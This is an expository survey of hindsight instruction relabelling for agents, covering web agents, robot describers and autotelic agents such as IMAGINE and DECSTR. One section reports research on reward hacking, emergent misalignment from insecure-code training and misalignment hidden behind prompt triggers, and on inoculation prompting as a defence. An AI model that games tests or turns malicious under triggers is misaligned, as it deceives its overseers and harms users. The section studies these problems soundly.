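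Both tasks took far more describing than a person would put up with. At ten seconds each, 406,000 descriptions would take over 1,100 hours. The researchers therefore used a simulated teacher. When the agent's route was close to the one requested, the simulated teacher repeated a request that a person had written for that route. Otherwise it used a sentence from a trained model, which could be wrong, or gave no description. The most reliable sentences therefore came when the agent had nearly succeeded, which might not be true of descriptions from a real person.

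The exploration program was essential. In validation, ADEL succeeded in 32.0% of navigation tasks and 88.0% of word edits when λ was 0.5. With λ at 0, the agent only attempted the requests, and it succeeded in 0.0% of navigation tasks and 0.2% of word edits. An untrained agent wanders aimlessly or writes meaningless formulas, and descriptions of such behaviour rarely resemble anything people would request. With λ at 1, the agent only explored, and it succeeded in 29.4% of navigation tasks and 55.7% of word edits. The drop was larger in word editing because random formulas cover only a small part of what people might want done to a word, while random short routes cover a house fairly well.

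Without the exploration program, ADEL did worse at navigation than the agent rewarded for success, which reached 22.4% in validation. Some of descriptions' lead over rewards may therefore come from the program, which already contained information about what a sensible route looks like.

### How many descriptions an agent needs

*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) addresses the question that the convergence proof left open. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an instruction and a context, such as the layout of a house, and produces a response, such as a route. The teacher then supplies the instruction that would have fitted the response, but the agent never finds out how well it did.

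Regret measures the agent's performance as the total amount by which its responses score below the best possible ones. A response's score is the probability that the teacher would describe it with the instruction the agent received. Suppose the instruction is "fetch the blue key", and the teacher would use exactly those words 60% of the time to describe the best response, which is fetching that key. If the agent instead fetches something that the teacher would describe that way only 10% of the time, its regret for that round is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. An agent is learning if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

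Misra and colleagues first prove a limit on how well any algorithm can do. If there are K possible responses, then for any algorithm there is some world in which its regret over T rounds is at least √(KT)/8, with a probability of at least about 9%. Their proof uses a world with two instructions, A and B. The teacher labels nearly every response A or B by tossing a fair coin, but labels one response A slightly more often. To follow instruction A, the agent has to find that response, which takes many repeated trials of all K.

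This is manageable for a small set of responses, but ten steps with four choices at each make about a million routes. For the limit on average regret to fall to 0.01 per round, T would have to be about 160 million, far more rounds than a robot could complete before wearing out.

The world in the proof is unhelpful because the teacher's words hardly depend on what the agent did. In the example with 100 outcomes, each outcome had its own description, and the agent could learn it from one example. But clear descriptions don't remove the dependence on K altogether. If exactly one route in a million gets the description "You opened the red door", and the other descriptions give no hint of which one, the agent still has to search for that route.

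What an agent needs, then, is for the description of one response to be informative about others. Misra and colleagues make this precise with a low-rank condition. They assume that a short list of numbers summarises each response in its context, that another list of the same length summarises each instruction, and that the probability of the instruction given the response is the product of the two:

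P(x | y, s) = f(x) · g(y, s).

Here x is the instruction, y is the response and s is the context. Each list contains m numbers, and m is the rank. One can think of the numbers as features, such as how far the route goes towards the kitchen or whether it ends at a blue object. When the teacher says "blue" after the agent fetches a blue key, the agent also learns something about fetching blue balls.

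The LORIL algorithm estimates f from all the descriptions so far. It then scores each response by the estimated probability that its description would be the instruction, adds a bonus for features it has seldom tried, and chooses the response with the highest score. Under the low-rank condition, its regret grows roughly as √T, multiplied by a factor that depends on m and on how many candidate versions of f it has to consider, but no longer on the number of possible responses. Four times as many rounds would therefore roughly halve the average regret per round.

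However, the agent has to know g in advance. That is, it must already have a good way of summarising its own behaviour, and it learns only how words relate to that summary. Misra and colleagues say the problem becomes substantially harder without this assumption. An agent today could take its summaries from a network trained on images or video. These may be adequate, but the proof wouldn't cover any errors in them.

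In a simulation that satisfied all the conditions, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method. In a second test, the agent had to pick the image that matched an instruction about an object's type and colour. The low-rank condition didn't hold in this test, and the advantage fell to 4.8%. Neither task was meant to be hard to explore, so the tests show that the algorithm works, but not that it could find the right route among a million.

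*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) extends this kind of theory to language feedback in general. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses about what earns reward and discards those that conflict with the feedback. Its regret depends on how wrong the remaining hypotheses could be about the actions it takes. Under this theory, a description of behaviour helps only if it rules out a hypothesis about reward. "You picked the blue mushroom" doesn't rule one out by itself, but it can when the learner knows that its task is to do what people ask and is still learning what "blue" means.

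### Luck that looks like skill

Hindsight relabelling goes wrong when the outcome depends on chance. Imagine an agent that can either roll a die or place it with a chosen face up. Before training, it rolls the die 90% of the time and places it with the six up the other 10%. Whenever a six is showing, the teacher truthfully says "You got a six." Because the agent rolls so often, 60% of these sixes come from rolls. If the agent imitates the examples with that label, it will roll 60% of the time when asked for a six and succeed only half the time, even though it could succeed every time by placing the die.

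The agent has learned which action it usually took before hearing the words, but it needed to know which action makes the words most likely. That action is placing the die, which always gives a six, while a roll gives one only a sixth of the time. LORIL avoids this mistake by estimating the probability of the description given the response. ADEL instead learns which response usually came before the description, and its proof avoids the difficulty by assuming a consistent teacher. A teacher who describes a lucky roll as getting a six isn't consistent in the required sense, because nobody who wants a six would request a roll from an agent that can place the die.

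Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that more data doesn't fix the problem. They studied agents that learn by imitation from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each labelled with the reward it earned. In their example, one action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the recordings contain both actions equally often, a third of the attempts that earned 1 were gambles. An agent asked to earn 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time and lose 0.17 on average, however many recordings it has. The attempts in which the gamble lost have a different label, so they don't affect what the agent does when asked to earn 1.

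They also prove that such an agent can reach a goal reliably if and only if knowing that an attempt achieved the goal doesn't change the odds of anything that happened by chance during the attempt. Rolling a die meets this condition, because knowing that the die was rolled doesn't reveal the result, but rolling a six fails it, because knowing that the goal was achieved reveals how the die landed.

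Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help to predict chance events. It then labels each attempt with its group's average reward, so every gamble gets the label −2.5, whether it won or lost. This raised the average reward on the gambling task from −0.02 to the maximum of 1. It also raised performance, scored so that 1 is the best possible result, from 0.80 to 0.99 at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and from 0.57 to 0.81 on a version of the number puzzle 2048.

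Relabelling with reinforcement learning has the same weakness, even though the agent keeps collecting new attempts. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) takes an ordinary world and adds an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. With 100 places, the action has a 1% chance of reaching any particular one. But wherever the agent lands, hindsight experience replay stores the action as a successful way of getting there, so the agent learns to take it every time, whatever the goal.

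Blier and Ollivier also prove that the bias disappears in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, if the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. Many simulated robots and video games come close to meeting these conditions, which probably explains why the method works so well in practice. Unlike a kitchen with a toddler in it, the room with the red door meets them as long as the agent can undo whatever it does.

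Several researchers have looked for corrections that change the learning algorithm rather than the labels. *USHER* (2022) gives relabelled examples different weights to cancel the bias, and reports higher success rates in a range of worlds with random outcomes. Štrupl (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, derives explicit estimates of how the stability of the learned policies depends on the probabilities with which actions lead to new states.

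A teacher who uses language could instead describe only what the agent controlled, by saying "You rolled the die" rather than "You got a six", which gives the agent credit for the result. But someone who watches a single attempt often can't tell what the agent controlled from what happened by luck, as when a robot knocks a cup and it lands upright. Several attempts at the same thing would make this clearer. The method in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* may give some protection against crediting luck, because it scores the whole group of attempts under the new instruction. If the robot knocks the cup in all eight attempts and it lands upright in one, the seven spills count against knocking it.

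## Descriptions written by models instead of people

Language models can now cheaply describe what an agent did. Ding (2026) reports in *AgentHER* that relabelling 3,000 failed attempts by web agents cost $2.98, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that price, the 406,000 descriptions that Nguyen and colleagues' navigation agent needed would cost about $400. The harder problem now is ensuring that the descriptions are good enough to learn from.

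### An agent that captions its own successes

One early solution was to let the agent learn to describe what it had done. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, put an agent in a BabyAI room with ten objects and asked it to fetch one, such as a tiny light blue ball. Whenever the agent succeeded, the instruction also described what it had done. The researchers used these successes to train a second network to produce a matching instruction from the final scene. When the agent failed, this network relabeled the attempt with an instruction that matched how it ended.

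The method works because naming an object is easier than learning to find it. The describer got roughly 20% of instructions right after training on about 1,000 successes, and about 70% after 5,000. An agent without relabelling succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps. An agent given perfect labels by a program quickly reached about 40%, and one given labels by the learned describer did nearly as well.

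However, the describer needs those first 1,000 successes, which a random agent can collect by chance in a small room. If the agent could practise only on the red door, which takes ten actions, the describer would have nothing to learn from. The describer can combine words in new ways, but it can't use a word that never appeared in an instruction the agent carried out.

### From annotators to vision-language models

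Robotics researchers first relied on people to write descriptions. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) recorded people steering a simulated robot around a tabletop scene with no set task. They cut the recordings into clips of one or two seconds and asked untrained annotators what instruction would get the robot from the first frame to the last. Like hindsight instructions, these annotations described finished behaviour in the form of commands.

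The annotators labelled less than 1% of the data. For the rest, the last image of each clip served as the goal, and one policy learned from both images and sentences. The robot learned how to move things from the images, so it needed the sentences only to learn which words matched goals it could already reach. *Interactive Language* (2022) later built a dataset of nearly 600,000 demonstrations by labelling behaviour after it was recorded.

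Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) used a model for most of the labelling in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*. They had 80,000 demonstrations that people had performed by remote control in an office kitchen, following 551 standard commands. Annotators wrote two descriptions of each of 2,800 demonstrations after looking at its first and last frames. The researchers used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well a sentence matches an image. They then used it to choose labels for the full set from 18,719 candidate sentences, some written by the annotators and some by the language model GPT-3.

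With the new labels, the robot succeeded at 60.0% of trials with instructions it had never seen, compared with 42.5% when it learned only from the standard commands and the annotators' descriptions. The new labels helped it follow phrases such as "the can in the middle", which the standard commands lacked. Rewording the existing labels without looking at the images made the robot worse. Replacing words with synonyms, for example, reduced its success to 27.5%. The benefit therefore came from describing what was in the scene.

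CLIP could only choose among existing sentences. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) used Flamingo, a vision-language model that writes its own. The agent lived in a simulated house and could lift objects but didn't know their names. It made about 10,000 attempts at "Lift an object". Flamingo received the last image of each attempt with the question "What is this object?", and its answer became the new instruction. Training on these labels raised the agent's success at lifting the requested object, one of ten in the room, from 7.1% to 64.4% of trials. With perfect labels, it would have reached 97.9%.

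When the researchers asked Flamingo about colour instead, using the same recordings, the agent learned to lift things by colour and succeeded in 80.6% of trials with five colours. They also told Flamingo which things a fictional John Doe liked, and the agent learned to "lift something John Doe likes". It succeeded in 76.7% of trials when he liked food and disliked toys, but in only 64.2% when his preferences followed no pattern (guessing would give 50%). Many descriptions of an attempt can be true, so a describer has to know which of them the learner needs.

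### Exploring first and writing the task afterwards

Web agents can learn from descriptions even without a failed task. *Go-Browse* (2025) distinguishes two ways of collecting their training data. In the instruction-first approach, a model proposes a task and an agent attempts it. In the interaction-first approach, an agent explores a website without a concrete task, and a model then writes a task that fits what the agent did.

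A model that proposes tasks from a site's front page can propose impossible ones, such as deleting a post the user has no right to delete. It also can't propose tasks that involve content several pages deep, because it hasn't seen those pages. A task written as a description of a successful visit is feasible if the description is true.

*BAGEL* (2024) introduced this approach for language-model agents, using the labelled visits as examples in the agent's prompt. Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *NNetNav* that BAGEL didn't scale well to real websites because it had no good way of exploring them. An agent clicking around a large site mostly does things nobody would ask for.

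Their remedy is to describe the visit while it is still going on. A language model is given an invented persona, such as a particular kind of shopper, and starts browsing. After every four actions, the same model is prompted to summarise the visit so far as an instruction, then prompted again to judge whether the actions fulfil it. The visit ends if they don't; otherwise, the instruction and actions are added to the training set and browsing continues. The reasoning is that complex tasks consist of simpler ones, so a visit that makes no sense after eight actions is unlikely to make sense after forty. Finally, the model goes through each stored visit and chooses a new action for every page, this time given the instruction, so that the trained agent doesn't copy aimless clicks.

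This produced over 10,000 demonstrations from 20 websites. Murty and colleagues used them to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Its success rate rose from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, and from 4.4% to 35.2% on WebVoyager, which uses live sites. The best version on each benchmark was trained on demonstrations from the same kind of site.

These gains include everything a small model can learn from a larger one, so they don't isolate the effect of writing the task afterwards. A smaller experiment, which used the same number of demonstrations for each method, comes closer. Instruction-first data brought the model to 4.2% on WebArena, and interaction-first data brought it to 7.2%. When the researchers kept the tasks found by exploring but had the large model carry them out again, the result was 6.0%. On these figures, more than half of the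 advantage came from finding better tasks, and the rest came from using the original visits.

*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses exploration only to find tasks. A program works through the buttons and menus of phone apps and websites, saving the screen before and after each action. GPT-4o describes the step, for example as "click the dropdown to display options", and then guesses a larger task that might include it, such as configuring the app's settings. The larger task isn't a description of behaviour, because nobody has performed it yet. GPT-4o then attempts it, and a separate prompt is used to score the attempt from 1 to 5. Attempts with higher scores are more likely to appear in training. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, a model trained this way succeeded 17.4% of the time, against 9.8% for the best version trained on tasks proposed without exploring.

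Many systems published in 2026 combine exploration with automatic checks. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), an agent explores a website for up to 20 steps, and a model uses the record to write tasks. *OS-Helix* (2026) does something similar for desktop software but passes each task to an independent agent that writes a program to verify it.

*ToolSpace* (2026) stays closer to a description. It starts with a sequence of software tool calls that has already run, and a language model writes a request based on the sequence and the changes it made. The request leaves out the tools' names and order, since a user wouldn't know them. The system also generates checks on the final state, key intermediate states and the information returned. It then reruns the sequence and keeps the request only if every check passes. The resulting dataset includes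 21,385 trajectories with at least five tool calls each.

Other systems still begin with the instruction. *EvoCUA* (2026) and *Qwen-CUA* generate each instruction together with an executable check, and *Qwen-CUA* also tests its tasks on agents to remove ambiguous or impossible ones. The check can score any number of new attempts, whereas a description only certifies the attempt it describes, so an agent that keeps practising the task would need a separate judgment of each new try. This is probably why computer-use researchers now often use exploration to find tasks and programs to score the attempts.

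### Getting more out of failures

Ding applies hindsight relabelling to web agents that failed at a task they were given. Suppose an agent has to find a supplier below a certain price, compares seven, and ends up with one just above the limit. The agent has failed at its task, but it has carried out a good price comparison.

The method has four stages. First, a program classifies each failed attempt and discards those with nothing worth saving. A second program lists what the agent found or did, using only the recorded observations. The language model gpt-4o-mini then writes a request that the attempt would satisfy, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different company, judges whether the attempt satisfies it. The last stage converts the accepted pairs of requests and attempts into training data. Normally both models must be sufficiently confident, and 2,144 of 3,000 failures passed.

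Ding trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on 200 WebArena tasks that were not used to collect the data. With only 500 successful attempts to learn from, it succeeded at 17.8% of the tasks. Adding the relabelled failures raised this to 26.5%, or to 24.0% without extra training that taught the model to prefer the new request to the original one as a match for the attempt. Randomly assigned requests gave 20.4%, perhaps because a mismatched attempt still shows how to operate a website. Better matching therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it.

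The gains shrank when the next failures came from the trained model. Two more rounds raised success only to 28.2%, and the models accepted a smaller share of the new labels each time. A better agent presumably has fewer easy failures to learn from.

Robots have more to gain because each attempt takes time on a physical machine. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, which relabels whole groups of attempts as described in the previous section, includes a test on a real robot arm. The arm first learned nine other tasks from 20 demonstrations each. It then had to put a green container in a bowl. At first it could not do this at all, and it often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabelling and 22% without. The vision-language model wrote the descriptions, but a person still judged success on the original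 task in both cases.

The model is prompted to describe what the robot "ACTUALLY DID" as a single command, after first checking for physical contact, such as an object shifting when the gripper touches it. If there was no contact, the model outputs "Nothing" and the algorithm discards the label. When the model later scores the other attempts against the new command, it can output "unsure", which counts as half a success. Removing either the "Nothing" or the "unsure" option made relabelling less useful.

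In a simulated version of the same method, the researchers shuffled the new commands among groups of attempts but kept all the scores. The robot's success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%, so mismatched labels were useless here, unlike in Ding's experiment.

### How describers go wrong

A false description teaches the agent a wrong meaning, but how much harm it does depends on the kind of mistake. Cideron and colleagues tested random mistakes by changing words in correct labels that each named four properties of an object. When each property had a 50% chance of being wrong, only about 6% of the labels were completely correct, yet the agent still did 80% as well as with perfect labels.

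Random mistakes are tolerable because they partly cancel out. If a describer calls blue keys "blue" half the time and spreads its mistakes over several other colours, "blue" is still the most common word for them. But if it calls every blue key "green", the agent will learn that "green" means blue, and more data will reinforce the mistake. We therefore can't infer much from noise tests like this one about how an agent would learn from a vision-language model that repeatedly confuses the same two objects.

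Sumers and colleagues found that more accurate labels can make an agent perform worse. When they gave Flamingo example images with correct answers, the share of its labels containing the right object name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell from 64.4% to 52.9%. Without examples, Flamingo often made mistakes that did little harm, such as calling the racket a ping-pong paddle, because nobody later asked the agent for a ping-pong paddle. With examples, Flamingo used only the ten names it had seen and guessed when it was uncertain, so its mistakes attached words that people would use to the wrong objects.

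The researchers therefore distinguish accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, from precision, the share of task-relevant labels that are correct. For example, if two describers each label 100 attempts, one might give 55 correct names, 5 wrong ones and 40 irrelevant remarks, while the other gives 77 correct names and 23 wrong ones. The second is more accurate (77% against 55%), but the first is more precise (92% against 77%). In their statistical analysis, precision had nearly ten times as large an effect on the agent's success as accuracy did.

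A model should not provide a description when it is unsure. When Flamingo was given examples, discarding the half of its labels with the lowest confidence raised the agent's success rate from 52.9% to 78.6%. Without examples, Flamingo's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly, and the same filter raised the success rate only from 64.4% to 66.1%.

Xiao and colleagues faced the same choice between more labels and better ones. People checked the labels for 50 episodes to estimate their accuracy.

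| Labels kept | Relabelled episodes | Estimated accuracy | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| Confidence of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| Confidence of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Confidence of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Best label for each episode | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Best three | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Best ten | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |

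Using the largest set of labels gave worse results than using none. The two strictest filters differed by only three trials out of 80, which is too few to show that 0.2 is the best threshold. But labels can evidently be useful even when nearly a third of them are false.

More recent describers do better, at least with text. Three annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of Ding's accepted web labels to be valid. With one model instead of two, the figure was 94.1%. Without any confidence threshold, 15% of the labels were invalid and the trained agent's success fell from 26.5% to 22.3%. About 39% of the rejected labels in the sample were also valid, but discarding them is reasonable when a new label costs a tenth of a cent.

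Vague descriptions do less damage but also teach less. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) points out that "pick up the ceramic bowl" describes a grasp from the left just as well as a quite different approach. An agent trained on the same words for both can't learn to choose between them on request. The Qwen team therefore had a vision-language model write detailed captions of each episode, which people reviewed and corrected. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) instead uses such a model to split long demonstrations into shorter steps and label each one. This helped two existing robot models follow text instructions better in simulation.

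Describing one trajectory in more detail may still not be enough. If every recording from a corridor shows the robot going straight ahead, it can succeed while ignoring its instructions. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models generate alternative instructions for the same situations, along with matching actions. Robots trained on the enlarged data succeeded about twice as often in navigation tests as those trained on the original data. The alternatives aren't descriptions, because the robot never carried them out. They add a contrast between what the robot did and what it would have done if someone had asked for something else, which a describer can't provide.

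A description can also be true and specific but useless because it names something nobody wants, such as "You moved the cursor over the logo." To avoid this, Ding asks the describing model for something a user might request, while Sun and colleagues link a small step to a larger purpose. But a model's idea of what people want may be wrong, and linking a step to a purpose adds a guess to the observation.

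### Accurate labels for bad behaviour

Relabelling also makes unwanted behaviour a correct response to some instruction. Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear the table and it sweeps the plates onto the floor. Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat this as a failure. Relabelling instead trains the robot on a true description of what it did, "You swept the plates onto the floor", so it gets better at doing that on request.

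That may be safer than it sounds, because the behaviour becomes attached to a request that hardly anyone makes. Researchers who train language models deliberately use a similar idea, called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) consider training examples in which a program passes the one test provided but fails on everything else. They add to each prompt an instruction asking for this kind of program, then train the model on the altered examples. They hope the model won't write such programs in normal use, when the instruction is absent.

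*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the method as changing the context of the training data, so that the model learns a different association between prompts and behaviour. Hindsight relabelling does the same thing when it keeps a trajectory and replaces the sentence. Wichers and colleagues suggest an even more similar version for reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to an ordinary prompt and then trains on that response with the altered prompt in its place. But hindsight relabelling is meant to produce sentences that people will use, while an inoculation prompt should never appear again.

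Tan and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, tested models trained on insecure code. Such training can make a model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When the training prompts said "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models very rarely behaved this way without a special prompt. But "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and even "You write secure code" elicited it. The models had evidently linked the behaviour to the prompt's topic as well as its meaning.

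According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that the method only partly protects against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. Another analysis it cites attributes some of the effect to training with a fixed prompt, whatever that prompt asks for. Common interventions can hide misalignment "behind contextual triggers", according to the subtitle of *Conditional misalignment* (2026). *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger by adding examples of good behaviour under other prompts, including prompts that tell the model to reject the harmful instruction.

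These experiments concern language models, so they are only indirect evidence about robots. The microwave experiment offers a little more evidence. The robot trained on attempts relabelled "Put the mug inside the microwave", yet it stopped going for the mug when told to close the door. So rewarding a behaviour under a description that matched it didn't make the robot do it more often under a different command. But this may be because the robot was also still training on the original command, where going for the mug would have scored below average once some attempts succeeded.

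If the comparison holds, a describer that leaves out the harm is more dangerous than one that reports it. "You cleared the table" is true of the robot that swept the plates onto the floor, but this label would teach it to do the same for anyone who wants a clear table. Reporting the broken plates would protect those people, though the robot could still break plates for someone who asked. Discarding the recording would avoid teaching either lesson, but the robot would also lose anything else it could have learned from it.

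Labels cannot prevent harm that occurs while the agent is exploring. Murty and colleagues barred their agents from logging in or submitting content on live websites, ran at most ten at once, and made each wait half a second between actions.

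## Agents that turn descriptions into their own goals

Most of the methods described so far begin with a request, even if the agent ends up learning from something else it did. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") instead chooses its own goal and judges whether it has reached it.

Earlier autotelic agents mostly took states of the world as goals, such as a set of block positions or a camera image. This works badly when the world changes between attempts. An agent whose goal is a room with three red cats can't recreate it in a room with a dog and a lamp, but it can "grasp any animal" in either room. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, point out that an agent can also combine words into goals it has never encountered. But an agent that starts without any language must first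 learn the words. IMAGINE learns them from a caregiver who describes what it has done.

### A world with 256 goals

For IMAGINE, Colas and colleagues built a flat, square world called Playground. Each scene holds three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, food and water. Every object is red, blue or green. The agent can move around, grasp things and carry food or water to them. Animals grow if given either, plants grow only with water, and furniture doesn't grow. The agent receives each object's type, colour, size and position as numbers, but those numbers don't show that a cow is an animal.

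A small grammar built on the verbs "go", "grasp" and "grow" covers 256 achievable goals, such as "go top left" and "grow green cow". The researchers kept 64 of them for testing, so the simulated caregiver describes only the other 192. At the end of each episode, the caregiver checks the final scene and says each of those sentences that is true. An agent holding a red door hears at least five, from "you grasp red door" to "you grasp any furniture".

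IMAGINE turns the description "you grasp red door" into a goal by deleting "you". This is easy partly because Playground's English has no tenses; "You grasped the red door" would need a different verb form as well. The description and the resulting instruction have the same content and differ only in their direction of fit. If the sentence doesn't match what the agent does, the caregiver has made a mistake in the case of a description, and the agent has failed in the case of an instruction.

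The trained policy also works the same way whether a person or the agent chose its goal. In tests, the researchers chose the goals and ran 30 episodes for each. Sigaud and colleagues nevertheless write that nobody has demonstrated IMAGINE's potential to take instructions, because in the experiments it pursued only its own goals and the caregiver never encouraged one goal over another. Teaching by description and teaching by instruction can therefore produce the same kind of agent, though they differ in who picks the goals during training and who judges the attempts.

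### A learned judge

IMAGINE judges its own attempts with a reward function that it learns from the caregiver's descriptions. The function is a network that takes a scene and a sentence and outputs 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each description the caregiver gives at the end of an episode is a positive example, and each sentence the agent has heard before but doesn't hear this time is a negative one. The negative examples are reliable only because the caregiver mentions everything that is true. If a parent didn't mention that the cow had grown, the network would be trained as if it hadn't.

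The network examines the objects one at a time:

R(s, g) = 1 if f(sᵢ ⊙ α(g)) > 0.5 for at least one object i, and 0 otherwise.

Here sᵢ lists the features of object i and of the agent's body, including any changes since the episode began. The sentence g determines α(g), a list of weights between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. When the sentence contains "grow", the weights emphasise the change in the object's size. Because the same function f checks every object, whatever it learns about "red" from doors also applies to cats.

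Accuracy depends heavily on the network's design. When Colas and colleagues used a network that took in the whole scene at once, accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.60 on sentences the caregiver had used, where 1 is perfect, and from 0.64 to 0.22 on sentences the caregiver had never used.

The learned function also helps with hindsight relabelling. For each remembered moment, it checks 40 candidate goals and favours those the moment satisfies, so the agent can describe its own past without asking the caregiver again. After training, IMAGINE reached about 95% of the described goals in new scenes.

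### Inventing goals by swapping words

IMAGINE also makes up goals that nobody has described. If two sentences it has learned differ by one word, it treats those two words as interchangeable. For example, after learning "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can use "grasp green tree" to invent "grow green tree". Colas and colleagues took the idea from research on how children learn phrases and substitute words in them.

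From the caregiver's 192 descriptive sentences, the agent invents 136 new ones. Of these, 56 are among the 64 test goals. The other eight test goals all contain "flower", a word the caregiver never uses. The remaining 80 inventions are either impossible, such as "grow red lamp", or nonsense, such as "go left right". Once the agent starts inventing sentences, it takes half its goals from them. It can practise these goals because the learned reward function takes any sentence as input, although its output for an unfamiliar sentence may be wrong.

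On the 64 test goals, agents that invented goals from early in training succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that never did. Practising random strings of familiar words brought no improvement, so the benefit didn't come from variety alone. Replacing the impossible inventions with a larger number of random sentences brought no clear improvement either. Inventing goals didn't help agents whose policy took in the whole scene at once, which succeeded about 15% of the time whether or not they invented goals.

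Learning to grow plants accounts for most of the gain. The caregiver describes growing animals but never growing plants, and 48 of the 64 test goals involve growing plants or "living things", including four about flowers. Before the agent began inventing goals, it treated plants like animals and brought them food or water equally often, so it succeeded in growing them about half the time at best. It already did well on new combinations such as "grasp red tree" but failed on flowers. These rates average close to 51%, so the rise to 76% has to come mainly from plants.

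The agent improved because it was better at recognising when a plant had grown than at making one grow. Its reward function had learned from animals that "grow" means a change in size, so the function rewarded the agent's attempts to grow plants only when the plant got bigger. The agent gradually switched to water, although nobody had told it that plants need different treatment from animals. Learning a reward function from descriptions therefore has an advantage over only learning to imitate, because the function can correct behaviour that the caregiver has never commented on.

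### What the caregiver does besides describing

The caregiver also helped the plants grow. At the start of each episode, the agent announces its goal and the caregiver adds the object the goal names to the scene, along with a supply for "grow" goals. The supply is food or water for animals but always water for plants. The agent therefore practised growing plants almost entirely with water available and seldom had a chance to bring food. It's unclear how much it would have improved in scenes with randomly chosen objects.

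This help is substantial for other goals as well. If the program drew all three objects at random, a red cat would appear in about 3% of scenes, and a red cat together with food or water in about one scene in 260. An agent with the goal of growing a red cat would spend nearly all its attempts in scenes where this was impossible. Colas and colleagues compare the arranging to the way parents adapt a task to what a child can nearly do. The comparison is reasonable, but a parent who fetches the right toys does more than describe. None of the reported experiments removed the arranging to measure its effect.

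They did vary the descriptions. When the caregiver had only a 10% chance of being present in any episode, agents that invented goals did about as well on the test goals as agents that didn't invent goals but had the caregiver all the time. They did even better when the caregiver was present for the same total time, but entirely in the first 10% of training. Early descriptions presumably help more because the agent can use the judge it learns from them for the rest of its training. Agents that invented goals also matched the full-time group without invention when they heard one true description and one sentence that didn't apply, in only half of the episodes.

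Even a caregiver who leaves a tenth of the way through training would have to describe nearly 10,000 episodes, since half of a training run was 48,000. At ten seconds each, this would take a person about 27 hours, and the simulated caregiver often uttered several sentences per episode.

Colas and colleagues compared IMAGINE only with variants of itself, changing how it invented goals, how its networks processed objects and how much the caregiver said. Their results show that an agent can learn well from descriptions while setting its own goals. But they didn't train an agent in Playground with commands and rewards, so the results don't show whether instructions would have taught it faster or slower.

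### Skills first, words later

IMAGINE needs descriptions before it has any meaningful goals, whereas infants reach for things long before they understand the words for them. Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, built an agent called DECSTR that learns to act before it learns language. It controls a simulated robot arm facing three blocks. Nine yes-or-no values record which blocks are close together and which are above others, and 35 combinations of these values are physically possible. In the first phase, DECSTR learns to produce all 35 without any language.

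It chooses what to practise by tracking its own progress. It sorts the arrangements it has discovered into groups and selects group i with a probability proportional to

(1 − Cᵢ) × |LPᵢ|,

where C is its recent success rate and LP is the change in that rate. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time with one group, up 2 percentage points, and 40% of the time with another, up 20 points. The weights are 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so it spends about 98% of its time on the second. A skill that it is forgetting also gets more practice, because a fall counts as much as a rise.

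In the second phase, a simulated partner describes 5,000 of DECSTR's attempts, using a set of 102 sentences such as "get red above green". Each sentence describes one change in how two blocks are placed. A second network learns to propose final arrangements that fit a given sentence and starting arrangement. In the third phase, DECSTR receives the same sentences as instructions, picks one of the proposed arrangements as its goal and tries to build it. It carried out 89% of instructions at the first attempt and 99% within five, partly because it could try a different arrangement after a failure.

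This is a fairly direct demonstration that sentences an agent learned as descriptions can work as instructions. DECSTR also needed far fewer descriptions than the 406,000 that Nguyen and colleagues' agent received while learning to navigate, but its task was much simpler. The descriptions were easy to learn from because DECSTR's nine values already contained the distinctions that the sentences express. When the researchers replaced these values with block coordinates, the agent learned to place the blocks even faster, but the language network found at most 6% of the arrangements that fitted a sentence, and none for new sentences.

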